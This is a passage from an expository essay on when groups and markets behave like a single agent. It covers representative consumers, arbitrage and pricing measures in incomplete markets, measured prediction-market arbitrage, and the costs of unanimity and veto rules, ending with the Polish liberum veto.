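The condition is weaker when everyone shares the same goods, such as a public park. Then $V$ only has to take the form $h(a)f(x)+g(x)$, but this still rules out most of the standard models. Suppose two people share a reward. One has a constant relative risk aversion of 0.2 and the other has 0.8, where relative risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes gambling a given fraction of what they have. If they maximize the average of their utilities, their joint relative risk aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1 but about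 0.24 when it is 100, so no single person with constant relative risk aversion can represent them.

These two people still have a joint utility function, which is the average of their own. So Jackson and Yariv's theorem is a good reason not to assume that a group resembles its members, but it doesn't rule out a utility function that fits the group's choices.

### One consumer for one equilibrium

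It is much easier to build a representative that only has to match a single outcome. Jamilov (2023), in *Lecture 0*, presents a construction by George Constantinides, which assumes that members have concave utility functions and that markets are complete, so that people can trade every good, including payments that depend on future events. It works as follows:

1. Find an equilibrium, which consists of prices at which what people want to buy equals what is available. Under standard assumptions, no one can then gain without someone else losing.
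2. Find positive weights $\lambda_i$, often called Negishi weights, for which the equilibrium maximizes $\sum_i\lambda_iU_i(x_i)$ among all possible allocations.
3. For any totals $z$, let $U(z)$ be the largest value of this weighted sum that the members could reach by dividing $z$ among themselves.
4. Replace the members with one consumer who has the utility function $U$ and owns everything they owned. The original prices are still an equilibrium.

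For Alice and Bob, the weights are proportional to their wealth. If they are equally rich, we can give each a weight of 1, and the representative's utility is $3\ln a+3\ln g$ plus a constant, where $a$ and $g$ are now the total numbers of Apple and Google shares. If Bob is twice as rich, his weight is 2, and the representative's utility is $4\ln a+5\ln g$ plus a constant. With 150 shares of each company, the first function correctly prices a Google share at 1 Apple share, and the second correctly prices it at 1.25. The representative for one distribution of wealth therefore gives the wrong price for the other. Jamilov points out that redistribution can still matter when a representative exists.

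The construction can also fail when markets are incomplete. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulate an economy where capital markets are incomplete and people can't freely adjust how much they work. The resulting totals could come from a single household's choices only if its utility function were non-concave or changed over time.

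Using such a representative to predict the effect of a new policy is risky. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a model by Kupiec and Sharpe of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rules constrain only some investors, so imposing them changes the market's representative. Studying how the original representative would react to the rules would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about their effect on share prices.

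A representative consumer can match the market's purchases both before and after a change and still misjudge whether the change is good. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of total income, and a single consumer's choices match the sum of theirs. This consumer prefers one situation to another, but both people prefer the reverse. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) therefore distinguishes a positive representative, which only has to predict total purchases, from a normative one, which must also reflect people's welfare. A positive representative voting on a committee's behalf might accept a trade that every member would veto.

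### Totals that look inconsistent

Some markets have no representative even when everyone's income is fixed. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $8 to spend on apples and loaves of bread, and buy the following:

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Ann buys | Ben buys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | 4 apples | 2.5 apples, 3 loaves | 3.25 apples, 1.5 loaves |
| $1 | $2 | 3 apples, 2.5 loaves | 4 loaves | 1.5 apples, 3.25 loaves |

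Ann's choices are consistent. When apples cost $1, she could have bought four of them for $4, so she evidently prefers three apples and 2.5 loaves to four apples. That basket would have cost $8.50 when apples cost $2, so she couldn't afford it then. Ben is consistent too, with the roles of apples and loaves reversed.

Their average purchases are inconsistent. Each average basket costs $8 at the prices they paid for it, but $6.25 at the other prices. A single consumer who bought these baskets would each time have passed up the other one when it was $1.75 cheaper. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing X when Y is affordable and also choosing Y when X is affordable.

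If one person really preferred each basket to the other, a trader could charge them for swapping back and forth forever, but the trader can't do this to Ann and Ben. Suppose they have bought a total of 6.5 apples and three loaves at the first prices. The trader offers to replace these with the other total, three apples and 6.5 loaves. At the first prices, that total costs $12.50, compared with the $16 they spent. However they divide it, at least one of them will get a basket worth less than $8. That person could have bought that basket with money left over but chose something better, so they veto the swap.

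Likewise, if Ann and Ben instead start with three apples and 6.5 loaves, one of them will veto any swap for 6.5 apples and three loaves. The apparent cycle is a pair of refusals, like David and John's refusals to swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction. It looks like a cycle because the totals don't show that Ann is better off in one situation and Ben in the other.

A market's total demand need not behave like one consumer's, even if everyone in the market has textbook preferences. A person's excess demand is what they want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. If everyone has textbook preferences, the market's total excess demand varies continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether it must have any other properties,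 and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that it need not.

In Debreu's version, for any function with these three properties and any minimum price above zero, there is a group of people whose total excess demand equals that function whenever all prices are above the minimum. Each person owns some of every good, prefers more to less, and prefers mixtures to extremes. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, the group needs no more people than there are goods. Mantel later proved that such a group exists even if each person must buy goods in the same proportions at every level of wealth.

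Ann and Ben have fixed incomes instead of goods to sell, and economists took much longer to solve that version of the problem. *Aggregation and Market Demand* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 1999) proves that with at least as many people as goods, any sufficiently smooth function under which spending equals total income can be the market's demand near a given set of prices. The result holds only near those prices because people can't buy negative amounts, which restricts total demand over a wider range of prices.

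The result about excess demand, called the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, concerns what some group of people could do, so it doesn't imply that most markets behave strangely. Giraud and Quah note in *Heterotic Models of Aggregate Demand* that total demand satisfies the weak axiom if every member obeys the law of demand. To test this law, we hold a person's income fixed, multiply the change in each good's price by the change in the amount the person buys, and add up the results. The sum must never be positive. When apples become $1 cheaper and loaves $1 dearer, Ann buys one fewer apple and 2.5 more loaves, so her sum is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, which breaks the law. She seems to put apples first and buy bread only when cheap apples leave her with money to spare.

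Differences between people can also make a market more orderly than its members. Giraud and Quah cite a result by Werner Hildenbrand about people whose incomes differ but who would all buy the same things at the same income. If their choices satisfy the weak axiom, and there are always fewer people at higher incomes than at lower ones, the market obeys the law of demand even if some members don't.

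Chambers and Echenique (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, discuss work by Brown and Matzkin showing that data on prices and individual holdings can contradict the theory of market equilibrium, even though data on equilibrium prices alone can't. They also find that a representative consumer is easy to construct if the analyst may choose how income is distributed. They treat this as a warning, since an analyst with that much freedom learns little about the market by constructing one.

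Knowing who owns what may still not be enough to determine prices, because some markets have several equilibria. In *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices*, Loi and Matta (2026) construct markets with three or more goods in which goods move gradually among three people until everyone has what they started with. Tastes and the total amount of each good stay the same throughout. Yet if we follow an equilibrium price continuously as the goods move, we can end up at a different equilibrium price for the same market. With three goods, such a market needs at most eight people. Loi and Matta don't claim that such cases are common, or that real prices would follow this path.

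### Totals or allocations

Ryan Kidd and a colleague searched the economics literature for a theorem that would support Wentworth's claim about markets, but found none general enough. Gorman, like Jackson and Yariv, assumes that the representative takes a particular form, whereas Kidd and his colleague wanted to assume only that the market's choices are coherent. The colleague later reported being 90% sure that economists use "representative agent" to mean that a market's preferences resemble a typical member's. If so, the term leaves open whether the market has a complete ranking.

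They are right about Gorman's and Jackson and Yariv's theorems. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem comes closer to what they wanted, because it allows market demand to violate the weak axiom, and no utility function over totals, of any form, fits such demand. But that theorem compares what people would buy at different prices from the same starting point, while Wentworth's argument concerns a sequence of trades. The example with 150 Apple and 150 Google shares supports his argument for at least one market without a general theorem.

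Soares replies that a market should rank allocations of goods to people, not total quantities. Nobody claimed that a market must have preferences over how many peppers it contains, and it can reasonably treat Alice gaining 25,000 peppers differently from Bob gaining them. If the market ranks allocations, the distribution of wealth is no longer hidden. This removes the contradiction in the same way that splitting New York into two states made the traveler's preferences consistent.

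But the market's preferences still have gaps. Alice would veto a move from an allocation in which she and Bob are equally rich to one in which Bob is twice as rich, and Bob would veto the reverse. The market is therefore a committee with a veto rule over allocations, and it has no utility function over them.

Soares expects capable members of a group to make agreements that complete their preferences. Paul Samuelson modeled such a group as a household that redistributes its income to maximize its joint welfare, and under mild conditions this household acts like one consumer. If Alice and Bob formed such a household and kept weights of 1 and 2 on their utilities, they would respond to every offer like a consumer with utility $4\ln a+5\ln g$, regardless of their earlier trades.

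Alice might not like the results. Suppose she has 75 Apple and 30 Google shares, Bob has 75 and 120, and an outsider offers 30 Google shares for 20 Apple shares. In an ordinary market, Bob could make the trade alone, without changing Alice's shares. The household would also accept the trade, but it would then divide the new totals to maximize its weighted sum, leaving Alice with 65 Apple and 36 Google shares. She prefers what she had, so the pair can behave like one consumer only if she gives up her veto.

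## Pricing trades when markets are incomplete

The prices of existing assets limit the price of a new one, because some prices would allow arbitrage, an opportunity to make money without risk. Traders can therefore find these limits without knowing the market's preferences over allocations. Delbaen and Schachermayer (2006), in *The Mathematics of Arbitrage*, give the example of a dollar that costs €0.999 in Frankfurt and €1 in New York. A trader who buys a million dollars in Frankfurt and sells them in New York makes €1,000, and can repeat the trade until the prices move. The book likens arbitrage to a "money pump", a box from which you can take one €100 bill after another.

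This trader pumps the market as a whole, but not any one person in it. The seller in Frankfurt and the buyer in New York each made one trade at a price they accepted, as Ann and Bob did when each bought a ticket from the bookmaker. A trade is also arbitrage if it costs nothing, can't lose money and has some chance of making money, so a free lottery ticket counts even though a gain isn't guaranteed.

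### When a market has no arbitrage

The first fundamental theorem of asset pricing is that a market has no arbitrage exactly when it has a pricing measure. A pricing measure assigns a positive probability to every possible outcome so that each traded asset's price equals its expected payoff, discounted for the interest that money could earn in the meantime.

A pricing measure rules out arbitrage. If a trader buys a portfolio entirely with borrowed money, its average gain under the measure is zero. A portfolio that never lost money and sometimes made some would have a positive average gain, so no such portfolio exists.

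To see why the absence of arbitrage guarantees a pricing measure, suppose interest is zero and a share costs $100 today and will be worth $120, $100 or $80 tomorrow. Someone who buys $h$ shares with borrowed money gains $(20h,\,0,\,-20h)$ in the three outcomes. Plotted in three dimensions, these gains form a line through the origin. An arbitrage would be a point on this line, other than the origin, with no negative coordinate. The line has no such point, so some plane contains the line and has all such points strictly on one side. The perpendicular to the plane that points toward that side has three positive coordinates, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives a pricing measure.

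In this example, the pricing measures are $(q,\;1-2q,\;q)$ for every $q$ between 0 and 1/2, since these make the share's average value $100. If the share could only rise or stay at $100, buying it with borrowed money would be an arbitrage. No pricing measure would exist, because an average value of $100 would require a rise to have zero probability.

*Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets* (Harrison and Kreps, 1979) introduced pricing measures in what Duffie (1994) calls more or less their definitive form. In 1981, Harrison and Stanley Pliska proved the fundamental theorem of asset pricing for finitely many outcomes. Schachermayer's *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* traces the idea to philosophers' work on betting. In 1955, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony showed that a family of bets allows no riskless profit exactly when one set of probabilities prices them all.

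The theorem is harder to state when trading is continuous. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be practically certain to win eventually, so the theory limits how much debt a trader can take on. It must also exclude a "free lunch with vanishing risk", Delbaen and Schachermayer's term for a sequence of strategies that approach an arbitrage while their largest possible loss shrinks to zero.

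### A call option with many possible prices

Suppose someone wants to sell a call option on the share, which gives its owner the right to buy the share for $100 tomorrow. The owner will use this right only if the share rises to $120, so the call pays $20 in that case and nothing otherwise. Its value under a pricing measure is $20q$, where $q$ can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The call can therefore have any price between $0 and $10 without creating an arbitrage.

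The seller can cover the call by buying half a share with the help of a $40 loan:

| Share tomorrow | Seller owes on the call | Half a share, after repaying $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $20 | $20 |
| $100 | $0 | $10 |
| $80 | $0 | $0 |

Half a share costs $50, so the seller needs $10 besides the loan. Someone who sold the call for $10 could buy this hedge, never lose anything and make $10 if the share stayed at $100. That would be an arbitrage, so the price must be below $10. It must also be above zero, because someone who got the call for free could make money and couldn't lose any.

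Kohn's *Derivative Securities* shows that hedging portfolios and pricing measures always give the same bounds on a payoff's price. The upper bound is the cost of the cheapest portfolio that covers the payoff in every outcome, which equals the highest value the payoff can have, or approach, under a pricing measure. The lower bound is the cost of the most expensive portfolio that never pays more than the payoff. Schachermayer's *Utility Maximisation in Incomplete Markets* (2004) proves that neither bound is itself an arbitrage-free price unless the two coincide.

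The call has only one possible price if the share can't stay at $100. In the University of Oxford's course notes *B8.3 Week 2 2019* (2019), the share has a 90% chance of rising to $120 and otherwise falls to $80. The call's average payoff is $18, but its price must be $10, because half a share bought with a $40 loan costs $10 and pays exactly what the call pays. Even the most optimistic investor has no reason to pay more than that for the call. The only pricing measure gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, whatever the actual odds.

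A market is complete if traders can copy every payoff in this way. The second fundamental theorem is that a market without arbitrage is complete if and only if it has only one pricing measure. *A stochastic calculus model of continuous trading* (Harrison and Pliska, 1983) proves this for continuous trading. The version for single payoffs is that traders can copy a payoff if and only if every pricing measure gives it the same value. *Characterizing Attainable Claims* (Tehranchi, 2010) gives a new proof of this version.

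A put option gives its owner the right to sell the share for $100, so it pays $20 if the share falls to $80. With three outcomes, nobody can copy the call or the put alone. But buying a call and selling a put gains $20 if the share rises and loses $20 if it falls, the same as buying a share with borrowed money. Every pricing measure values this combination at zero, so the call and the put must have the same price, though that price could be anything between $0 and $10.

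Choosing prices one at a time is therefore dangerous. Suppose a trader buys a call for $8 and sells a put for $2. Both prices are within the range, but the other party can also buy a share with borrowed money. The payoffs then cancel, and the other party keeps $6 in every outcome. To be safe, the trader has to take all prices from the same measure.

If the call trades at $4, then $20q = 4$, so $q$ must be 0.2 and only the measure $(0.2,\,0.6,\,0.2)$ is left. The market is now complete. A ticket that pays $10 if the share stays at $100 must cost $6, because a trader can copy it by borrowing $40, buying half a share and selling one call, which costs $50 − $40 − $4 = $6.

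Traders in real markets can rarely copy an option exactly. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, only a few continuous-time models are complete, including the Black–Scholes model, and their elegance can mislead people into thinking that traders can copy any option in practice. Braouezec (2017) instead accepts a range of prices from a model with three outcomes, and uses quoted prices for options on the S&P 500 share index to estimate how much the index might move.

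### A committee of pricing measures

We can treat the pricing measures as a committee in which each member values a trade at its average gain under one measure and objects if that value is negative. Schachermayer's 2004 results imply that a trader can hedge a trade so that it never loses money exactly when no member objects.

The committee would buy the call only if it were free and sell it only for $10 or more. Between those prices it has a preference gap, like the mug owner with two inner valuations. Once the call trades at $4, only one member is left and the gap closes. In general, a complete market gives this committee complete preferences, because its one remaining member can rank any two payoffs.

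The veto rule also requires at least one member to gain. If a trade's value is at least zero under every measure and positive under some measure, the hedged trade never loses money and sometimes makes some. This committee therefore accepts exactly the trades that a trader could turn into arbitrage.

A trader who required every measure to agree would thus trade only when there was a chance of profit and no risk of loss. Suppose the trader thinks the share has a 1% chance of rising to $120, so the call costs its seller 20 cents on average. The committee would still refuse to sell it for $9.99, because the call is worth almost $10 under the measure with $q = 0.4998$. Like an agent that refuses every offer, this trader never suffers a sure loss but misses many good trades.

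The parallel also fails because David and John can compensate each other or sign contracts to give up vetoes, and pricing measures have no equivalent. Market prices, rather than agreement, determine which measures remain in the set. When the call starts trading at $4, only one is left.

A pricing measure doesn't have to be anyone's belief either, but some measures do describe what real investors would pay. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth. They have different beliefs about the share:

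| Investor | Chance of $120 | Chance of $100 | Chance of $80 | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30% | 50% | 20% | $5 |
| Bob | 18% | 70% | 12% | $3 |

If they can trade only the share, each will want to hold exactly one. An extra dollar is then worth 1/120 to Alice if the share rises, 1/100 if its price doesn't change and 1/80 if it falls. Multiplying these values by her probabilities and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which is a pricing measure with $q = 0.25$. Alice would therefore pay $5 per call for a small number of calls. The same calculation gives $q = 0.15$ for Bob, who would pay $3.

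Alice and Bob agree on the price of the share because they can trade it, but they disagree on the price of the call. If they can also trade calls with each other, Alice will buy from Bob. Once neither can gain from further trade, the share still costs $100 and the call costs $4, so they both have the same measure.

### How traders choose a price within the range

The $5 and $3 values are utility-based prices, at which an investor is indifferent to buying or selling a small amount of an asset. These prices always lie within the arbitrage-free range, but they depend on the investor's beliefs, wealth and other holdings. Two banks using this method can therefore quote different prices for the same option.

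Good-deal bounds require less detail. Their premise is that extremely attractive offers won't last, even if they aren't quite free money. A common measure of attractiveness is the Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the gain varies.

Suppose a trader thinks the share has a 25% chance of rising, a 50% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance of falling. The trader buys the call for $c$ dollars and hedges by borrowing half a share and selling it. Together, the call and the hedge pay $10 if the share moves in either direction and nothing if it doesn't. The average gain is $5-c$ and the standard deviation is 5, so the Sharpe ratio is $(5-c)/5$. For a trader who sells the call and takes the opposite hedge, it is $(c-5)/5$. If no offer in this market can have a Sharpe ratio above 0.4, the call must cost between $3 and $7, a narrower range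 than $0 to $10.

*The Theory of Good-Deal Pricing in Financial Markets* points out that the Sharpe ratio can miss arbitrage. A free ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 is an arbitrage, but its average gain is $10 and its standard deviation is about $99.50, so its Sharpe ratio is only about 0.1. Some researchers instead use the ratio of average gains to average losses, which is infinite for an arbitrage. If this ratio can't exceed 2, the call must cost between about $3.33 and $6.67. Others base the test on a utility function.

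A third method keeps the committee but changes its members. In *Pricing and hedging in incomplete markets*, Carr, Geman and Madan (2001) have the investor choose several sets of probabilities and a floor for each. A hedged trade is acceptable if its average payoff is above the floor under every set. Suppose the investor wants an average gain above zero if the share has a 50% chance of moving, and will tolerate an average loss of up to $3 if the chance is only 20%. Buying the hedged call for $4 gains $6 if the share moves and loses $4 if it doesn't. The averages are a gain of $1 and a loss of $2, so the trade passes both tests. At a price of $6, it would fail the first test.

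This committee is small enough to trade often, and some of its members accept an average loss. But the accepted trades can't add up to a sure loss as long as at least one member vetoes every trade whose average payoff, under that member's probabilities, is below zero.

### Can traders pump real markets?

Prediction markets are good places to look for arbitrage, because each ticket pays either $1 or nothing. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and tickets on them cost 30, 33 and 34 cents. Someone who buys one of each pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1.

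*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage in Polymarket prediction markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) finds only $291,424 for the same period, and about $1.12 million in data that run from Polymarket's early years to markets listed by the end of 2025.

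The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Saguillo and colleagues group trades made within about half an hour of each other and include those that leave out unlikely outcomes. A trader who leaves out an outcome loses the whole stake if it happens, so such a trade is a good bet rather than a money pump. Gebele and colleagues count only complete sets of tickets bought within ten minutes, and tickets that traders bought and then exchanged through Polymarket within seconds.

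Gebele and colleagues also exclude price differences between "yes" and "no" tickets on the same outcome, which account for $10.6 million of the larger estimate. Polymarket in effect keeps one list of orders for both tickets. In a week of data containing 308 million messages, Gebele and colleagues found only 20 mismatches, all apparently errors in the data feed. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) covers the same kind of mismatch in basketball markets and, according to Gebele and colleagues, reports a few that traders could have used.

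The lower estimate is closer to what a money pump means, though it excludes anyone who took as long as eleven minutes to complete a set. It also excludes $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes in December 2025, because those trades looked like coordinated transfers. Across the 259 million trades in the data, the remaining arbitrage averages less than half a cent per trade.

How well prices resist arbitrage seems to depend on how quickly traders can get their money back. Someone with "no" tickets on two of the three candidates is certain to receive at least $1, and will receive $2 if the third candidate wins. Polymarket lets them exchange these tickets immediately for $1 and a "yes" ticket on the third candidate, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could have exploited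 through the existing exchange, and 2,098 in the opposite direction. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no such exchange, the two kinds were about equally common. The systems also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the exchange caused the change. Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype of the reverse exchange, which would allow a more direct test.

Gebele and colleagues examined the duration of 624 episodes of mispricing, and 366 stayed open for more than 50 minutes. Among the rest, the median duration on the side without an exchange was about 16 seconds. A long-lasting gap may not be an arbitrage. If the election is a year away and savings earn 4%, 97 cents in the bank will grow to almost $1.01, which is more than the three tickets would return for the same 97 cents.

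Collecting a real profit can be risky. Saguillo and colleagues note that one part of a trade may go through while another fails. A trader who has bought the first two tickets for 63 cents may find that the third now costs 40, so the set costs more than it will pay. A trader may also run out of money while waiting for prices to converge. Suppose the same ticket costs 40 cents on one platform and 43 on another. Someone who buys the cheaper one and sells the other will make 3 cents if they can wait for the result. But if the difference first grows to 10 cents and they can't provide more collateral, they may have to close both positions and lose 7 cents. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) is the classic treatment of such constraints. Gebele and Matthes found persistent price differences between equivalent tickets on different prediction platforms, where traders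 can't cancel a ticket from one platform against a ticket from another.

Competition has reduced the remaining profits. The median profit from a Polymarket exchange was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Changes in which markets people traded may explain part of this decline.

Wentworth's claim that nobody can pump a market was about ideal markets, where traders don't have to wait for their money. Each person's right to refuse a trade isn't enough to protect a real market, since Ann and Bob both gladly bought the bookmaker's tickets. Competition among people trying to pump the market does protect it, because their trades push prices back into line, and their profits are the cost of that protection.

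## What unanimity costs in real groups

Requiring unanimity protects a committee from money pumps, but the committee spends time bargaining and fails to adopt some good proposals. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members should have to agree once a group takes these drawbacks into account.

### How many members should have to agree

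The book's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes someone choosing a voting rule for a class of future decisions. This person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm this person will suffer from other members' decisions. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of any bargains the group fails to make.

External costs are highest if any single member can act for the group. If every resident could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, they would all order too many. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity. Decision costs rise as more people have to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock expect them to rise steeply near unanimity. A member gains nothing by being stubborn if the group can replace them with someone more reasonable, but under unanimity the group needs every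 member's agreement.

The best rule has the lowest total cost. With invented numbers for a group of ten, it might look like this:

| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $0 | $90 |
| 4 | $45 | $5 | $50 |
| 6 | $24 | $10 | $34 |
| 8 | $8 | $20 | $28 |
| 9 | $3 | $35 | $38 |
| 10 | $0 | $80 | $80 |

Requiring a ninth vote would prevent $5 of harm but add $15 in bargaining costs, so this group should require only eight. The best number depends on the kind of decision. People will want something close to unanimity before the group can change their property rights, but will accept far fewer votes for mosquito control. According to the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, someone who cared only about decision costs would choose a dictator.

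Later critics objected that unanimity favors the status quo. The political theorist Brian Barry imagined five travelers in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. If the rule can change only by unanimous agreement, one smoker can block a ban where smoking is already allowed, and one nonsmoker can keep a ban in place where it isn't. External costs are zero under unanimity only if we don't count harm that is already happening.

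In 1969 Douglas Rae proposed judging a voting rule by how often the group's decision matches what a member wants, so that unwanted inaction counts as much as unwanted action. Suppose five members are each equally likely to favor or oppose a change, independently of the others. A member then gets their way 69% of the time under majority rule and only 53% under unanimity. Michael Taylor proved that no rule does better than majority rule by this standard. But a group that fears being drained has good reason to count unwanted action as worse than unwanted inaction.

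Joel Guttman made a related objection in 1998, that a few people can veto a project that would harm them slightly and help others a lot. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply that if the gains exceed the losses, some version of the project that compensates the losers could win everyone's consent. This is true in principle, but who has to compensate whom still depends on the status quo, so the nonsmokers must pay the smoker in the compartment where smoking is allowed by default, and the smoker must pay them in the other.

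### How quickly agreement becomes rare

If each of $n$ members independently approves a proposal with probability $p$, they all approve it with probability $p^n$. When $p$ is 0.9, a proposal passes 59% of the time with five members, 35% with ten and about 6% with 27. Allowing one objection in the group of 27 raises its pass rate to 23%, and allowing two raises it to 48%. For that group to pass half its proposals unanimously, each member would have to approve about 97.5% of them.

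Real members don't decide independently. If they all disliked the same tenth of proposals, 90% would pass however large the group was. People also revise proposals until the others will accept them. The formula therefore gives a rough idea of how much revising and bargaining a large group has to do.

### Why members withhold their consent

Suppose ten neighbors can pave their shared road for $60. If the paved road is worth $5 to each of them, they have an honest reason to veto the project, because no way of dividing the cost would leave them all better off. Their vetoes save the group $10.

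Now suppose paving the road is worth $10 to each of the ten neighbors. They could pay $6 each and all gain $4. But if two of them each demand $20 for their signatures, the other eight would have to pay $100 ($60 for the paving and $40 for the signatures) for something worth $80 to them, so the road stays unpaved.

The neighbors can also fail without anyone making demands. If each must pay in proportion to what they say the road is worth to them, they have a reason to name a low figure. If they all say $5, the road will seem to be worth less than it costs, whether or not the figures are true. In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that the chance of funding a project can fall toward zero as a group grows, even if the project is almost certainly worthwhile. This happens when members' values are private and independent, anyone can refuse to take part, some members might value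 the project at less than an equal share of its cost, and the cost per person stays the same as the group grows.

Whoever drafts the proposals has a different kind of power. If only the treasurer may propose how to divide the cost, the treasurer can charge each of the other nine $9.99, pay for the road and keep $29.91, and everyone would sign. A treasurer who dislikes roadworks can block the road by proposing nothing, and an outside official with the sole right to draft proposals would in effect have an extra veto.

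More discussion may settle a misunderstanding, but it also lets a hold-out delay longer. A group that keeps getting stuck should therefore find out why before it changes its rules. If members are hiding how much a proposal is worth to them, a fixed division of the cost removes the reason to lie. If the person drafting the proposals is causing the deadlock, other members need the right to make their own.

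### Veto players

Many governments contain something like a unanimous committee. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. A president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition can be one. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members within each one hold more similar positions.

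The distance between veto players can matter more than their number. Suppose a city spends $4 million on parks, and one party in its governing coalition wants to spend $7 million while another wants $9 million. If each prefers budgets closer to its ideal, the first will accept anything from $4 million to $10 million, and the second anything from $4 million to $14 million. Adding a third party that wants $8 million changes nothing, because it accepts every budget the other two both accept. Adding one that wants $5 million limits the coalition to at most $6 million, and adding one that wants $3 million blocks any increase.

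The third condition applies to veto players that decide by majority vote, such as a legislative chamber. If members disagree about several issues, different majorities may accept different changes, whereas members who think alike accept or reject a change together. So the shifting majorities that let a trader pump a group also make policy easier to change.

The textbook chapter *Veto Players* adds proposal power to this list of conditions. In the two-party coalition, the budget will be $7 million if the first party drafts it and $9 million if the second does. Testing such a theory requires knowing what the players want. Ganghof (2003) distinguishes studies that assume the players' preferences from studies that try to measure them.

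### Experiments with voting rules

Miller and Vanberg tested whether unanimity makes people bargain harder. They had 48 students at Oxford divide £20 in groups of three, with new groups in each of 15 periods. Half the students decided by majority and half by unanimity. Everyone proposed a division and voted on all three proposals in their group, and a random draw picked the one that counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again.

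In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference was statistically significant, though the test treated repeated votes by the same people as independent. Part of the difference arises simply because unanimity requires more votes, but individuals were also tougher under it. Theory predicts that a person who rejects an offer can expect about 30% of the original money from the next round. When people were offered roughly that share, they rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people are more careful under majority rule because the next proposal may leave them out.

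In the last ten periods, 78% of proposals under majority rule did leave one person with nothing, while almost all proposals under unanimity gave everyone at least 30%. Unanimity also limited the drafter's power. People who left someone out under majority rule typically kept almost 60% for themselves, but under unanimity nearly everyone asked for 40% or less.

The protection was cheap in this experiment. A failed first round cost a group £2, so at these failure rates the average loss was about 60p under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. For an extra 11p each, members avoided a roughly one-in-four chance that a proposal would give them nothing. A group that loses half its money with each delay would pay much more for the same protection.

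Giving only one member a veto also causes delay. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues in which, in some groups of three, one person could block any decision. The members with a veto got larger shares, and their groups took longer to agree than groups without a veto.

In Miller and Vanberg's *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), unanimity caused more delay than majority rule, and proposals failed more often in larger groups. But the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in large groups than in small ones. Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity to be especially slow in large groups, and the approval arithmetic also suggests a more discouraging result. In the experiment described in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, groups talked for longer when they needed unanimity, even though every second of discussion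 made it more likely that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal.

Delay can benefit a group. Suppose three people can divide $15 today or $18 tomorrow, when a random draw will decide who makes a final proposal. Each can expect $6 from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can buy one vote for $6 and keep $9, so the group settles early and loses $3. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay each of the others $6 and would keep only $3, so the group waits. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, found laboratory support for this kind of prediction. Unanimity did better than majority rule when waiting was worthwhile.

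### The Polish parliament

The best-known historical example of a damaging veto is the liberum veto in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. It let a single deputy end a session and cancel everything the session had passed. Historians usually date its first use to 1652, when Władysław Siciński objected to prolonging a session. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

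The veto was so destructive partly because all of a session's laws passed or failed together. A deputy who objected to one tax could threaten every other law. This made each vote worth more to anyone willing to bribe a deputy, as foreign powers did.

Suppose a reform would be worth $10 to each of ten members and would cost an outsider $20. Under unanimity, the outsider can block it by paying one member slightly more than $10. The other members could outbid the outsider, but they would be paying for a vote they would otherwise have had for free. If the reform needed only six votes, the outsider would have to pay five members more than $50 in total to avoid a $20 loss. A veto therefore protects members from harmful changes but also lets outsiders block beneficial ones cheaply.

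The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, under which the Sejm decided by majority. A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of May 3, 1791, which abolished the liberum veto. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. The veto was only one reason for the country's weakness, but it had made raising money for an army very hard.

### Vetoes in the European Union

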